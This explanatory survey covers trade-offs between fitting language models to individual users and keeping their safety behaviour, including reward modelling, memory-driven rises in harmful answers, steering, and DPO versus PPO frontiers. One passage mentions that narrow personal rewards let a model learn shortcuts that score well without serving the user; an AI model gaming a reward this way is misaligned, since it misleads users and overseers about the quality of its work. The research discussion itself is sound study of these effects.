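# Pareto frontiers between fit to individual users and retained safety

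## What a frontier between user fit and safety shows

Developers usually align a large language model with the preferences of many people at once. They ask annotators which of two responses is better, pool the answers, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts the response a person would prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it also teaches the model part of its safety behaviour, such as refusing to explain how to hurt someone. Personalization adapts the model further, to a single user. The adapted model may suit that user better but refuse harmful requests less reliably than the original, called the reference model. A Pareto frontier describes how much of one quality a developer has to give up to get more of the other. The idea came from economics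 over a century ago, but its use for personalized language models is recent, so much of the theory below comes from neighbouring fields that have used it for longer.

### Adapting a model to one user

The most direct method is to train a separate reward model for each user on only that user's choices. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares this with variants that need fewer resources. One uses a single reward model for all users and puts the user's identifier before the prompt. Another retrieves the three most similar choices from the user's history and shows them to a language model, which predicts the next choice. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each user's reward is a weighted sum of a few base reward functions, so ten responses from a new user are enough to estimate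 the weights.

A reward model only scores text, so the developer still needs a way to change what the language model writes. The developer can train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original weights unchanged. A provider could store such adapters for millions of users and switch between them, according to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026). The system can also keep notes on the user and put the relevant ones into the prompt, which changes no weights. A developer can also steer the model at inference, while it is running, by adjusting how strongly the reward counts.

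Training a model to fit a user can disturb safety because it changes weights that refusals also depend on. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies saw fine-tuning break a model's safety guardrails even when the new data held no malicious examples. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about LoRA adapters. A personal reward model has a further weakness because it learns from only a few judgements by one person. According to *One Adapts to Any* (2026), such narrow feedback makes it easier to mis-specify the reward, and the language model can then learn shortcuts that score well without serving the user.

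Evidence on steering at inference is more limited. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), increasing a strength setting from 0 to 2 raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, from 56.4 to 61.1, but lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.2 to 65.5. The experiment didn't involve individual users or test refusals, but it does show that changing one setting can change scores it wasn't meant to affect.

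Notes about the user in the prompt have the clearest effect. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models the same harmful requests with and without harmless memories of a user's life, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Without memories, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 14.5% of the requests. With memories, it did so for 24.5% to 29.3%, depending on the software that stored and retrieved them. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 9.0% to 30.9% in the worst case. Guo and colleagues suggest that a truthful detail, such as a hiking hobby, makes a dangerous question about fire look like a question about campfires. This explanation is supported by a further test in which they added conversations on one theme, such as money trouble, to the memories, and harmful answers rose mainly in the categories of request that matched the theme.

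### Operating points and dominance

The chart plots an adapted model by its per-user fit and its retained safety. Per-user fit is how well the model's outputs match one user's preferences. For a reward model, Dong and colleagues measure it as the share of that user's choices the model predicts correctly. Retained safety is how much of the reference model's safety behaviour remains after adaptation, measured with the same test before and after. In the example below, it is the share of harmful requests, out of those the reference model refused, that the adapted model still refuses.

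One trained or configured system gives one operating point. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 13 models, ends with the recommendation to treat personalization as something a developer turns up or down, with an operating point that depends on the task, the user's intent and the tolerable risk. (Its own measurements concern flattery and narrowed answers more than refusals.)

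One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of points that no other available point dominates. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, use the same definitions for a different problem, the trade-off between a lender's or a hospital's interests and fairness between social groups. Here are five invented systems, all adapted to the same user:

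| System | Per-user fit (%) | Retained safety (%) | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 55 | 98 | on the frontier |
| B | 65 | 86 | on the frontier |
| C | 75 | 82 | on the frontier |
| D | 60 | 84 | B dominates it |
| E | 70 | 80 | C dominates it |

Someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to use D or E. Among A, B and C, every gain in fit comes with some loss of safety. Moving from A to B raises fit by 10 points and lowers safety by 12, while moving from B to C raises fit by another 10 points and lowers safety by 4.

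The frontier also depends on which two measures are used. Gupta and colleagues took decision rules that were on the frontier for accuracy and equal true positive rates, then scored them by the profit and welfare they produced. Many of the rules fell in a small and often inferior region of the chart of profit against welfare. Changing the safety test could likewise put D on the frontier and take B off it.

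### The weighted and the constrained problem

To trace a frontier, a researcher trains or configures the system repeatedly over a range of values of one setting, which is called a sweep. Two standard formulations supply that setting. Let U(θ) be the average reward that a model with weights θ earns from the user, and C(θ) its average safety cost. The weighted problem is

maximise U(θ) − λ·C(θ),

where the penalty weight λ says how many units of user reward one unit of safety cost is worth. At λ = 0 the training ignores safety, and larger values push the solution towards lower cost. The constrained problem is

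maximise U(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ d,

where the constraint threshold d is the largest cost the developer accepts. Each value of λ or d yields one operating point, and the sweep yields the curve.

Chen and colleagues write down both forms for ordinary fine-tuning, with task performance in place of the user's reward. They set λ to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and obtain a curve on which lower task loss comes with higher safety loss. They use Orca, a general instruction dataset, as a stand-in for safety data, so the curve illustrates the method better than it measures any loss of refusals. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, come closer to the personal case. They split each person's reward into a part that differs between users and a safety part that all users share. They also vary a weight, mostly in experiments on simulated robots.

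The two formulations can select different points from the same set of systems. Define safety loss as 100 minus retained safety, so that A, B and C have losses of 2, 14 and 18. The weighted problem selects C when λ is below 1.25 and A when it is above, but never B. The constrained problem selects B for any threshold from 14 up to, but not including, 18. The weighted problem misses B because B lies below the straight line from A to C, and a weighted sum selects only points on the outer edge of the set, its convex hull. Provost and Fawcett prove this in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* for classifiers that trade missed cases against false alarms. Sweeping λ can therefore skip usable systems between the two ends of a curve. A method's label does not always show which problem it solves. Chen and colleagues, for example, state a constrained problem and then solve it by adding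 a weighted penalty.

Most sweeps of user fit against safety vary a setting from one of three families.

- A KL budget limits how far the adapted model's output distribution may move from the reference model's, measured by KL divergence.
- A penalty weight or constraint threshold sets how heavily training counts safety cost, or how much of it training may accept.
- A filter threshold sets the score above which a developer removes a training example or blocks an output.

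### Choosing at random between two models

A developer who has A and C can get intermediate results without training anything. For each incoming request the system flips a weighted coin and passes the request to C with probability p and to A otherwise. If both measures are averages over requests, then

fit = (1 − p)·55 + p·75 and safety = (1 − p)·98 + p·82,

which is the straight line from A to C. A fair coin gives a fit of 65 and a safety of 90, and this mixture dominates B. With p = 0.75 the safety is 86, equal to B's, and the fit is 70 instead of 65. B was on the frontier only for as long as the list held single models. The construction is a theorem in Provost and Fawcett, who flip the coin once per input, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) carries it over to agents that act over many steps. It also gives new techniques a cheap minimum to beat. A technique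 whose curve sags below the line between two existing models adds nothing on average that a coin could not supply, apart from the saving of running one model instead of two.

A frontier between user fit and safety describes average results. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) defines the frontier on expected returns, and *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that a mixture of policies delivers the intended average only after a large number of runs. A person who asks three questions gets only three random draws from the mixture, so their results may differ from that average.

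For worst-case measures, the straight line is wrong, and a mixture's true score can lie above or below it. Suppose safety means the refusal rate in the weakest category of harm. One model refuses 95% of requests about weapons and 60% of those about self-harm, and another does the reverse, so each scores 60%. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives a refusal rate of 77.5% in both categories, so the mixture scores 77.5%, which is above the line. Fairness research has the same structure when it judges a policy by its worst-off group. Gupta and colleagues show that, in this setting, randomized decisions can improve the frontier only under particular conditions on who gains and loses from a decision. The improvement in their experiments was close to zero.

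Safety can also mean the worst single answer anyone can extract. By that measure, a mixture that sends a quarter of its traffic to C is nearly as unsafe against a persistent user as C alone. If A always refuses a request and C always answers it, a user who submits the request ten times gets at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

### Three claims of superiority

A paper's claim that one technique is better than another may mean any of three things. Suppose technique X has measured (fit, safety) points of (55, 98), (65, 93) and (75, 70), and technique Y has (55, 96), (65, 90) and (75, 82).

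The weakest claim is that one point dominates another. X's middle point dominates Y's, but Y's last point dominates X's, so advocates of either technique can truthfully publish a pair in which theirs dominates. Such a pair doesn't show which technique is better even near that point, because the dominated technique may have a better setting that nobody tested.

A claim about a fixed safety level is more useful to a developer who must meet one. If the developer requires a safety of at least 92, X has a fit of 65 and Y only 55, but if the requirement is 80, Y has a fit of 75 and X 65. Provost and Fawcett open with a case of this kind, in which the best classifier is different under each of three limits on false alarms. Gupta and colleagues measure the difference in fairness between two classes of policy at the same level of performance and plot it across the whole range.

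The strongest claim for one technique over another is that its whole curve lies above the other's, so that it fits users at least as well at every safety level the two curves share. Neither X nor Y meets this standard, because their curves cross. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) states that comparing a single score for each curve, such as hypervolume, does not determine whether one set of points is better than the other.

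A technique can dominate when results are averaged over users and still be worse on both fit and safety for a good share of them. Lin and Brown's results show a similar pattern across tasks rather than users. They compare a version of their method with a plain weighted sum of rewards at a weight of 0.5. Averaged over six simulated tasks, their method dominates, with a reward of 0.92 against 0.82 and a safety cost of 0.02 against 0.05. On the mean results for each task, however, their method dominates in two, the weighted sum dominates in two, and neither dominates in the other two.

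### Measured frontiers and the best achievable one

Every published curve comes from a finite number of runs. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, call the result an approximation set to distinguish it from the true frontier that an ideal search would find. Approximation sets can differ in how close their points are to the true frontier and in how much of it they cover, a distinction that *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) also draws. More runs on the same test can only push a measured frontier outward or leave it unchanged, so a short sweep can understate how well a technique performs. Provost and Fawcett define the best classifier as one at least as good as any known classifier, which may not be the best possible.

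Researchers sometimes plot an "oracle", a system given information that the others lack, as a substitute for the true frontier. Lin and Brown's oracle has access to the real safety signal. But on one of the six tasks, the plain weighted sum matched the oracle's zero safety cost and earned 9% more reward, so the oracle was a strong baseline rather than an upper limit. The frontier also depends on the training data. When one user's preferences supplied ten times as much data as anyone else's, the weighted sum's frontier shifted away from the oracle at every weight, even though the algorithm was unchanged.

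Measurement error can make a frontier look too good. A frontier consists of the points that no other point beats, and when scores are noisy, some of those points are there by luck. Gupta and colleagues guard against this by choosing policies on one part of the data and scoring them on another. On hospital records of sepsis, with one decision rule for all groups and fairness measured as the gap between groups, the score for the whole frontier fell from 0.97 out of 1 on the data used for choosing to 0.16 on the fresh data.

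Measured results can contradict an ordering that is guaranteed in theory. The randomized policies in that study include the deterministic ones as a limiting case, so their true frontier cannot be lower. Yet in one test on German credit data, with separate rules for each group, the randomized policies scored 0.97 and the deterministic ones 0.98.

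## Measurements on models adapted to individual users

Few researchers have adapted a model to individual users and then measured both its fit to them and its safety. Dong and colleagues did so for reward models. They report a loss of safety on two of three datasets and call it the "personalization tax". Their results don't separate the loss caused by fitting one person from the loss caused by fine-tuning of any kind.

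### The personalization tax

Dong and colleagues compared eight systems, most of them built on LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. Two are baselines that don't personalize. One is an existing reward model without further training, and the other is a pooled reward model trained on all users' choices. Three more are the methods described in the previous section (separate models, user identifiers and retrieval), and the last three come from earlier papers. Personalized reward modeling learns a vector for each user and trains on a mix of that user's choices and shared preferences. Variational preference learning compresses a user's past choices into a hidden variable, which the reward model takes as input. Group preference optimization trains a small extra network to predict a person's choices from a few examples.

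The three datasets differ mainly in how much their users disagree. P-SOUPS is synthetic, and its simulated users have opposite preferences on expertise, informativeness and style, so at least one user disagrees with the others on every pair of responses. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for users, and at least one differs from the others on 87% of pairs. TL;DR contains human judgements of Reddit post summaries, and its five most active annotators disagree on 49% of pairs.

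With the most training data, personalized reward modeling predicted 88% of choices on Personal-LLM and 86% on P-SOUPS. Separate models for each user came second, with 86% and 80%. The pooled model predicted 74% on Personal-LLM and 49% on P-SOUPS, the latter no better than guessing. On TL;DR the methods differed much less, and only personalized reward modeling (68%) beat the existing reward model (65%).

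The safety test was a separate experiment. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already had training in safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on single users, and scored it before and after on RewardBench. This benchmark contains pairs of responses of which one is known to be better, and the score is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. They ran the same test on the pooled model:

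| Dataset | Reward model | Per-user fit (%) | RewardBench safety (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal-LLM | before fine-tuning | 62 | 92 |
| | pooled | 73 | 83 |
| | one per user | 77 | 88 |
| TL;DR | before fine-tuning | 65 | 92 |
| | pooled | 63 | 87 |
| | one per user | 65 | 93 |
| P-SOUPS | before fine-tuning | 51 | 92 |
| | pooled | 49 | 70 |
| | one per user | 66 | 82 |

In their abstract, Dong and colleagues report that personalization reduces safety by up to 20%. The models trained on single users lost less, with safety scores falling by 10 points on P-SOUPS (11% of the starting score) and 4 on Personal-LLM, and rising by 1 on TL;DR. Other results show losses of about 20 points. The pooled model and the model that reads the user's identifier each lost 22 points of safety on P-SOUPS, and the single-user models' score for ordinary chat on that dataset fell from 96% to 76%.

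Dong and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how much users disagree. On TL;DR, a majority vote already matches each annotator on 81% to 87% of pairs, so fine-tuning on one annotator has little to change. On P-SOUPS, the vote matches each user on only 51% to 59%. The safety losses follow the share of pairs on which any user dissents from the majority, but not the share on which at least 30% of users dissent, a stricter measure they also report. The stricter measure is 98% for P-SOUPS, 27% for TL;DR and 16% for Personal-LLM, yet Personal-LLM shows a safety loss and TL;DR doesn't. These results can't establish the cause, because there are only three datasets and they also differ in subject matter and in whether their users are real.

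The name "personalization tax" also fits the pooled model's results poorly, because this model isn't adapted to anyone, yet it lost more safety than the single-user models on all three datasets. On P-SOUPS it lost 22 points of safety, and its fit fell as well. The single-user models therefore dominate the pooled one on every dataset. Fine-tuning on data that has little to do with safety may lower the safety score regardless of who supplied the data, and contradictory labels may make the loss worse. The pooled model may also have seen more training examples, which could have the same effect.

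Averages over users leave out some information a developer would want. One of the eight simulated users in Personal-LLM agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs. In the main comparison, the pooled model predicted 35% of this user's choices, and a model trained on this user alone predicted 71%. Dong and colleagues consider the tax especially important for users like this one, but they report only one safety score per dataset, so the effect of this large gain in fit on safety is unknown.

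The single-user models were also trained on far more data than most people would ever supply. With 1,000 comparisons per user, their fit on TL;DR was 56%, below the 65% of the existing reward model. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that a separate model per user did poorly when each user had given only a few answers, because it couldn't learn from what users have in common. Group preference optimization reached 83% on new Personal-LLM users with 30 comparisons each, close to the 85% that single-user models reached with full data. It would be a more realistic candidate for a safety test, but Dong and colleagues did not run one on it.

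### Runs that would turn the pairs into a curve

For each dataset, the test gives one point for the starting model and one for each training method. On Personal-LLM, the starting model has a fit of 62% and a safety of 92%, and the single-user models have a fit of 77% and a safety of 88%. At the pooled model's fit of 73%, a random mixture of these two would have a safety of about 89%, 6 points above the pooled model's. A well-chosen intermediate model might do better than the mixture, but finding one requires varying a setting that limits the loss of safety, which Dong and colleagues didn't do. Points from the other datasets can't substitute for the missing intermediate points, since each dataset has its own users and scale of fit.

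On Personal-LLM, the single-user models' fit rose from 74% with 1,000 training comparisons to 81% with 10,000 and 86% with 100,000. These runs started from the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, which has had no safety training, so scoring them on RewardBench would not show how much safety is lost as fit improves. Measuring that would require a sweep that starts from the safety-trained reward model.

The version needing the least compute would keep the data fixed and scale each user's LoRA adapter to, say, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its trained strength, which requires no new training. A version needing more compute would mix safety comparisons into each user's data in rising proportions. Another option might be to vary α, a number between 0 and 1 that personalized reward modeling already uses to divide the training objective between the user's own choices and preferences that all users share. Dong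 and colleagues kept α at the value from the method's original paper. All of these runs would need the same held-out choices and the same safety test. They would also need several random seeds, because a difference as small as the one-point gain on TL;DR may be noise.

Even then, the curve would describe reward models. RewardBench measures how a reward model ranks finished answers, whereas a user talks to a language model trained against those rankings. A reward model that misranks 12% of the safety pairs may do little harm if the language model rarely writes the answers it overrates, but a lot if training pushes the language model towards them. How far training pushes it depends on the KL budget and on how reliably the language model refused harmful requests beforehand. The missing experiment is to train a language model against each user's reward model, at several KL budgets, and count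 its refusals. Work on deployed behaviour has so far varied other things, such as the memory system. Guo and colleagues found that systems storing abstract notes about a user weakened safety less than those storing detailed episodes.

### Steering towards a user's sensitivity to toxic text

In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) steered Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards each user's sensitivity to toxic language without changing the model's weights. They measured the text it wrote.

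They built the user profiles from PRISM, a dataset in which participants rated model responses from 0 to 100. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored every response in six categories: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. A user's sensitivity to category c is the average score of the responses that user rated, with disliked responses counting for more:

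s(c) = Σ d(r)·τ(c, r) / Σ d(r), where d(r) = 1 − rating(r)/100.

Here τ(c, r) is the classifier's score for response r in category c. Suppose a user gives a rating of 20 to a response with a threat score of 0.6, and a rating of 90 to a response with a threat score of 0.1. The weights are 0.8 and 0.1, so the user's sensitivity to threats is (0.48 + 0.01)/0.9, or about 0.54. If the ratings were swapped, the sensitivity would be about 0.16. A weakness of the formula is that a user who gives every response the same rating gets a profile equal to the average toxicity of the responses they happened to see. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may reflect exposure and classifier bias as much as real sensitivity.

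Their main results differ in the steering method used. They measured fit by scoring the model's answer and the user's preferred PRISM response in the six categories and averaging the absolute differences. The table shows how much each method reduced this error relative to the unsteered model, over 200 prompts and three random seeds, and whether the error fell in the categories to which each user is most sensitive.

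| Method | What it does | Error reduction (%) | Targets the user's own categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| URIAL | adds instructions and examples to the prompt | 47.4 ± 7.0 | little |
| PCAA | shifts the model's internal activations | 34.6 ± 0.9 | yes |
| CGD | penalises next words that a classifier finds toxic | 33.6 ± 8.5 | yes |
| CRR-L1 | picks the closest of eight answers | 31.2 ± 3.9 | yes |
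| EADS | contrasts a desirable and a toxic style at each word | 28.9 ± 5.2 | little |
| CRR-M | as CRR-L1, but allows for correlated categories | 28.5 ± 3.9 | yes |
| PBPO | has a second model rewrite the prompt | 28.4 ± 8.6 | little |

For the last column, Diaconescu and colleagues subtracted the pattern common to all users and compared what remained with each user's profile. They repeated the comparison with the profiles shuffled among users. URIAL, PBPO and EADS scored near chance. Most of URIAL's large improvement therefore seems to come from making the text milder for everyone.

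The study's results are hard to place on a chart of user fit against retained safety because it counts less toxic text as better fit, so the fit score already includes part of what a safety score would measure. The study does not separately test whether the steered model still refuses harmful requests.

The only losses the paper measures are in language quality. URIAL had the lowest accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and PBPO also did poorly. EADS kept the most knowledge and had the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, which Diaconescu and colleagues use as a sign of fluency. They write that, on the chart of error reduction against knowledge, PCAA, CGD and EADS dominate both methods that pick from finished answers. By the definition in the previous section, EADS can't dominate CRR-L1, because CRR-L1 reduces error more on average.

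The best method also differed between demographic groups. URIAL did well for White and mixed-race users, while CGD gave large improvements for Asian and Hispanic or Latino users. PBPO fit mixed-race users worse than no steering did. Diaconescu and colleagues advise caution because the groups differ in size, but an average over all users would have hidden the harm to mixed-race users.

Diaconescu and colleagues swept steering strength for only two of the seven methods, and only to choose a value for the main experiment. They recorded fit and perplexity at each strength, but not safety. For CGD they tried eight strengths from 1,000 to 30,000. Error reduction rose from 21.3% at 1,000 to 33.6% at 10,000. Above 10,000, error reduction fell and perplexity rose from 2.6 to between 7 and 12. Three of the eight settings (2,500, 5,000 and 10,000) form a frontier between per-user fit and fluency.

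These sweeps used a single random seed, so their shape is unreliable. At the strength the authors chose for EADS, the sweep showed an error reduction of 2.1%, while the main experiment, with three other seeds, showed 28.9%. They chose that strength because it did best on average over several seeds. The study lacks a frontier, which a sweep of all seven methods over several seeds, with refusals tested at each strength, would give.

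### Users who may receive different answers

Both studies apply one standard to all users in at least part of their scoring. But some users have a legitimate claim to answers that others should not get. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PALETTE*, give the example of a question about an isolate of the Nipah virus, which could be a security risk from a layperson and routine from a vaccine researcher. They define three sets of requests. Let G be the requests that general safety rules permit and U the requests that are legitimate for a particular user. Then

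- safe requests are in both G and U,
- allowed requests are in U but not in G,
- disallowed requests are outside U.

The disallowed set includes requests that are harmful from anyone and requests that are harmless in general but conflict with the user's needs. A user's wishes alone don't put a request in U. Tan and colleagues assume that the provider has first checked the user's credentials.

A fixed safety test mismeasures safety for users whose U differs from G. In an invented example, the reference model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test, but 10 of them are about virology and legitimate for a certain researcher. An adapted model that answers those 10 and refuses the rest has a retained safety of 90%, although it made no mistake for this user. A model that instead refuses the virology questions and answers 10 about building weapons gets the same score.

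A fixed test can also pass an answer that is unsafe for the person who receives it. *SafeCRS* (2026), a study of systems that recommend products and films, gives horror films and non-halal food as examples of items whose suitability depends on the user's age, culture or history of trauma. It also points out that common alignment methods apply the same safety limits to everyone. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), evaluators who knew the user's circumstances gave different safety scores from evaluators who didn't, and the gap was largest for highly vulnerable users. Adding realistic personal details to the prompt helped those users slightly but did not close the gap.

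Knowing the user can make a model safer, so personalization does not always trade off against safety. In *CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026), student profiles raised average safety scores from 1.8–2.5 to above 3.0 out of 5 in multiple risk domains.

One remedy is to compute each user's retained safety on the requests disallowed for that user and to count answers to allowed requests separately. Users' scores would then be harder to compare because they would come from different tests. Every test could still include the requests that are harmful from anyone, and a developer could report the score on those requests for all users.

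### One setting for everyone or one for each user

The same training setting can affect users differently, even when they all have the same safety standard. In the following invented example, a developer requires a safety score of at least 0.95 for each of two users and can train with a weak or a strong safety constraint. Fit and safety scores both range from 0 to 1.

| User | Constraint | Per-user fit | Retained safety |
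| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | weak | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| A | strong | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| B | weak | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B | strong | 0.75 | 0.95 |

If both users must share a setting, the developer has to choose the strong constraint, because the weak one leaves B's retained safety at 0.75, below the floor. Mean fit is then (0.70 + 0.75)/2 = 0.725. With separate settings, A gets the weak constraint and B the strong one, and mean fit rises to (0.80 + 0.75)/2 = 0.775. All of the gain goes to A, because B's model stays the same. Sending a share of both users' requests to the weakly constrained models wouldn't help, since any share would take B below the floor.

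Separate settings don't dominate the shared one on a chart of averages, because they lower mean safety from 0.96 to 0.95. They are better only when the developer sets a minimum level of safety for each user and maximises fit within that limit. If users, rather than the developer, choose the weight on harmlessness, user B could pick the weak constraint, and safety for B would then fall below the minimum.

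PCAA, the activation method in Diaconescu and colleagues' study, already adjusts one steering strength to the user. It applies the personal part of the steering fully when the estimate of the user's preferences looks reliable, and otherwise falls back on a direction common to all users. This rule depends on confidence in that estimate and sets no minimum level of safety.

To set a constraint for each user, the developer has to measure safety for each user, and small tests are unreliable. Suppose a setting gives B a true refusal rate of 92%, below the 95% floor. It would still pass a test of 100 harmful requests about 18% of the time. A developer who tries several settings and keeps the weakest one that passes will sometimes choose a setting that passed by chance. With 1,000 requests the same setting would almost never pass, but testing five settings for each of 1,000 users would then take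 five million responses. Developers could reduce that number by grouping similar users, but some members of a group might then get a setting that is too weak for them.

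## KL budgets and the comparison of DPO with PPO

Researchers often compare training methods by plotting reward against KL divergence from the reference model, and some have concluded from such a chart that one method dominates another. The reward in these experiments came from a sentiment classifier or from preferences pooled over many people, so none of them fitted a model to an individual user. They also plotted KL rather than retained safety. KL is a poor proxy for safety, which limits how far the results apply to personalization.

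### The objective and its exact solution

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the reference model writes response y, and q(y) the probability that the adapted model does. The KL divergence between them is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y)·ln(q(y)/p(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the adapted model favours responses that the reference model rarely writes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

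Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises

J(q) = Σ q(y)·r(y) − β·KL(q‖p),

averaged over prompts. Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and β is the price of one nat in units of reward. This is a weighted problem with KL as the cost. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its exact solution:

q*(y) = p(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the solution gives r(y) = β·ln(q*(y)/p(y)) + β·ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective gives J(q) = β·ln Z − β·KL(q‖q*). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when q equals q*.

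Suppose a user likes blunt answers, and the reference model answers a certain question bluntly or politely with probability 0.5 each. The blunt answer has a reward of 1 and the polite one a reward of 0. With β = 1, the solution gives the blunt answer a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Smaller values of β push it higher:

| β | Probability of the preferred answer | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
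| reference model | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The first 0.11 nats of KL raise the probability by 23 points, while the last 0.27 raise it by only 10. The exact frontier always has diminishing returns like these, because expected reward is linear in q and KL is convex. A sweep of β can therefore reach every point on it, unlike the sweep of λ that skipped system B in the earlier example. The β sweep does so only if training finds the exact solution each time.

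Two methods that solve the problem exactly for the same reward must trace the same curve. If their measured curves differ, the methods either learned different rewards or differed in how well they optimised.

### The DPO sentiment experiment

The usual way of approaching this solution was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the weights in many small steps as the reward model scores new responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor new responses during training. It relies on the fact that Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

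r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β·ln(q*(y₁)/p(y₁)) − β·ln(q*(y₂)/p(y₂)).

In the example with β = 1, the right-hand side is 0.38 + 0.62 = 1, which is the true difference in reward. DPO computes the right-hand side from the probabilities of the model being trained and adjusts the model until the result predicts which response people chose.

Rafailov and colleagues needed a task with a known true reward to compare the two methods, so they chose continuing film reviews in a positive tone. They first fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small language model, on reviews, then gave it the beginning of a review to continue. A sentiment classifier labelled the pairs of responses for training and supplied the true reward for testing.

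They varied the target KL for PPO (3, 6, 9 and 12 nats) and β for DPO (0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5). The sweep had 22 runs, including those for two simpler baselines and a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. Every 100 training steps, they measured each model's average true reward and its KL from the reference model, summed over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a response. They report that DPO's trade-off "strictly dominates" PPO's, and that DPO did better than even the PPO version with access to the true reward.

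That last version of PPO was meant to reach the exact solution for the true reward, which earns the most true reward possible at a given KL. DPO came closer to it, despite having seen only pairs of responses. The PPO runs must therefore have stopped well short of what their own objective allowed, and a better implementation or longer tuning could have raised their curve. Rafailov and colleagues had already normalised PPO's rewards and tuned its hyperparameters further, while DPO got almost no tuning.

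The measured curves also have many more points than the sweep has settings. Each run contributes a point at every 100th step, so four settings can produce dozens of points. A model saved halfway through training is a valid operating point because a developer could deploy it. But points from the same run share a random seed and training path, so a lucky or unlucky run shifts all of them together.

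The true reward is unknown for summarization and dialogue, so Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates instead of frontiers. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. For dialogue, they could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base version of Pythia-2.8B, and they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough substitute for PPO. The evidence that DPO dominates PPO at every KL comes only from the film reviews.

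### Later comparisons

A few months later, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) claimed in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that their method, P3O, beat both PPO and DPO. P3O is designed to address a weakness in PPO. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change which response is better, but it can change PPO's updates, because PPO also has to learn the general level of reward for each prompt. P3O samples two responses to each prompt and learns only from the difference between their rewards, so a constant has no effect. Its two versions differ in how they limit the size of an update.

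Wu and colleagues report that P3O had "strictly dominant frontiers" on a dataset of questions to an assistant, with models of 1 and 6 billion parameters. However, they compared version 1 of P3O with PPO and version 2 with DPO, so these charts don't show that either version dominates both methods. Their chart for summaries of Reddit posts does compare version 2 with both. At equal reward, DPO's KL was 25% higher than P3O's.

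Their results also reverse the earlier ordering of DPO and PPO. In their experiments, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO but was less efficient, meaning that it used more KL for the reward it gained. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | DPO study | P3O study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | film reviews | summaries and dialogue |
| Data for DPO | a fixed set of pairs | new responses, compared by a reward model |
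| Reward on the chart | the true reward | the reward model used in training |
| Interval between points | 100 steps | 500 steps |
| More efficient in KL | DPO | PPO |

Wu and colleagues suggest another reason. DPO moves the model towards the final solution without regard to the reward along the way, so models saved during training may achieve little reward for their KL even if the final model is good. If so, a curve drawn through these intermediate models can rank two methods differently from a curve drawn through finished ones.

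The comparison also depends on which reward is plotted. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models against a "proxy" reward model, then scored them with a "gold" one standing in for human judges. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but didn't measurably improve the gold reward. Wu and colleagues plot proxy reward, so a lead on their chart could also disappear under a gold reward. They did check their result by having GPT-4 judge the highest-reward model from each method. P3O won 57% of comparisons against PPO. DPO won 49.5% against P3O by the reward model's scores but only 45.4% by GPT-4's judgement, which fits their view that DPO's higher KL had harmed its answers. This check supports P3O at only one point per method, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the curve.

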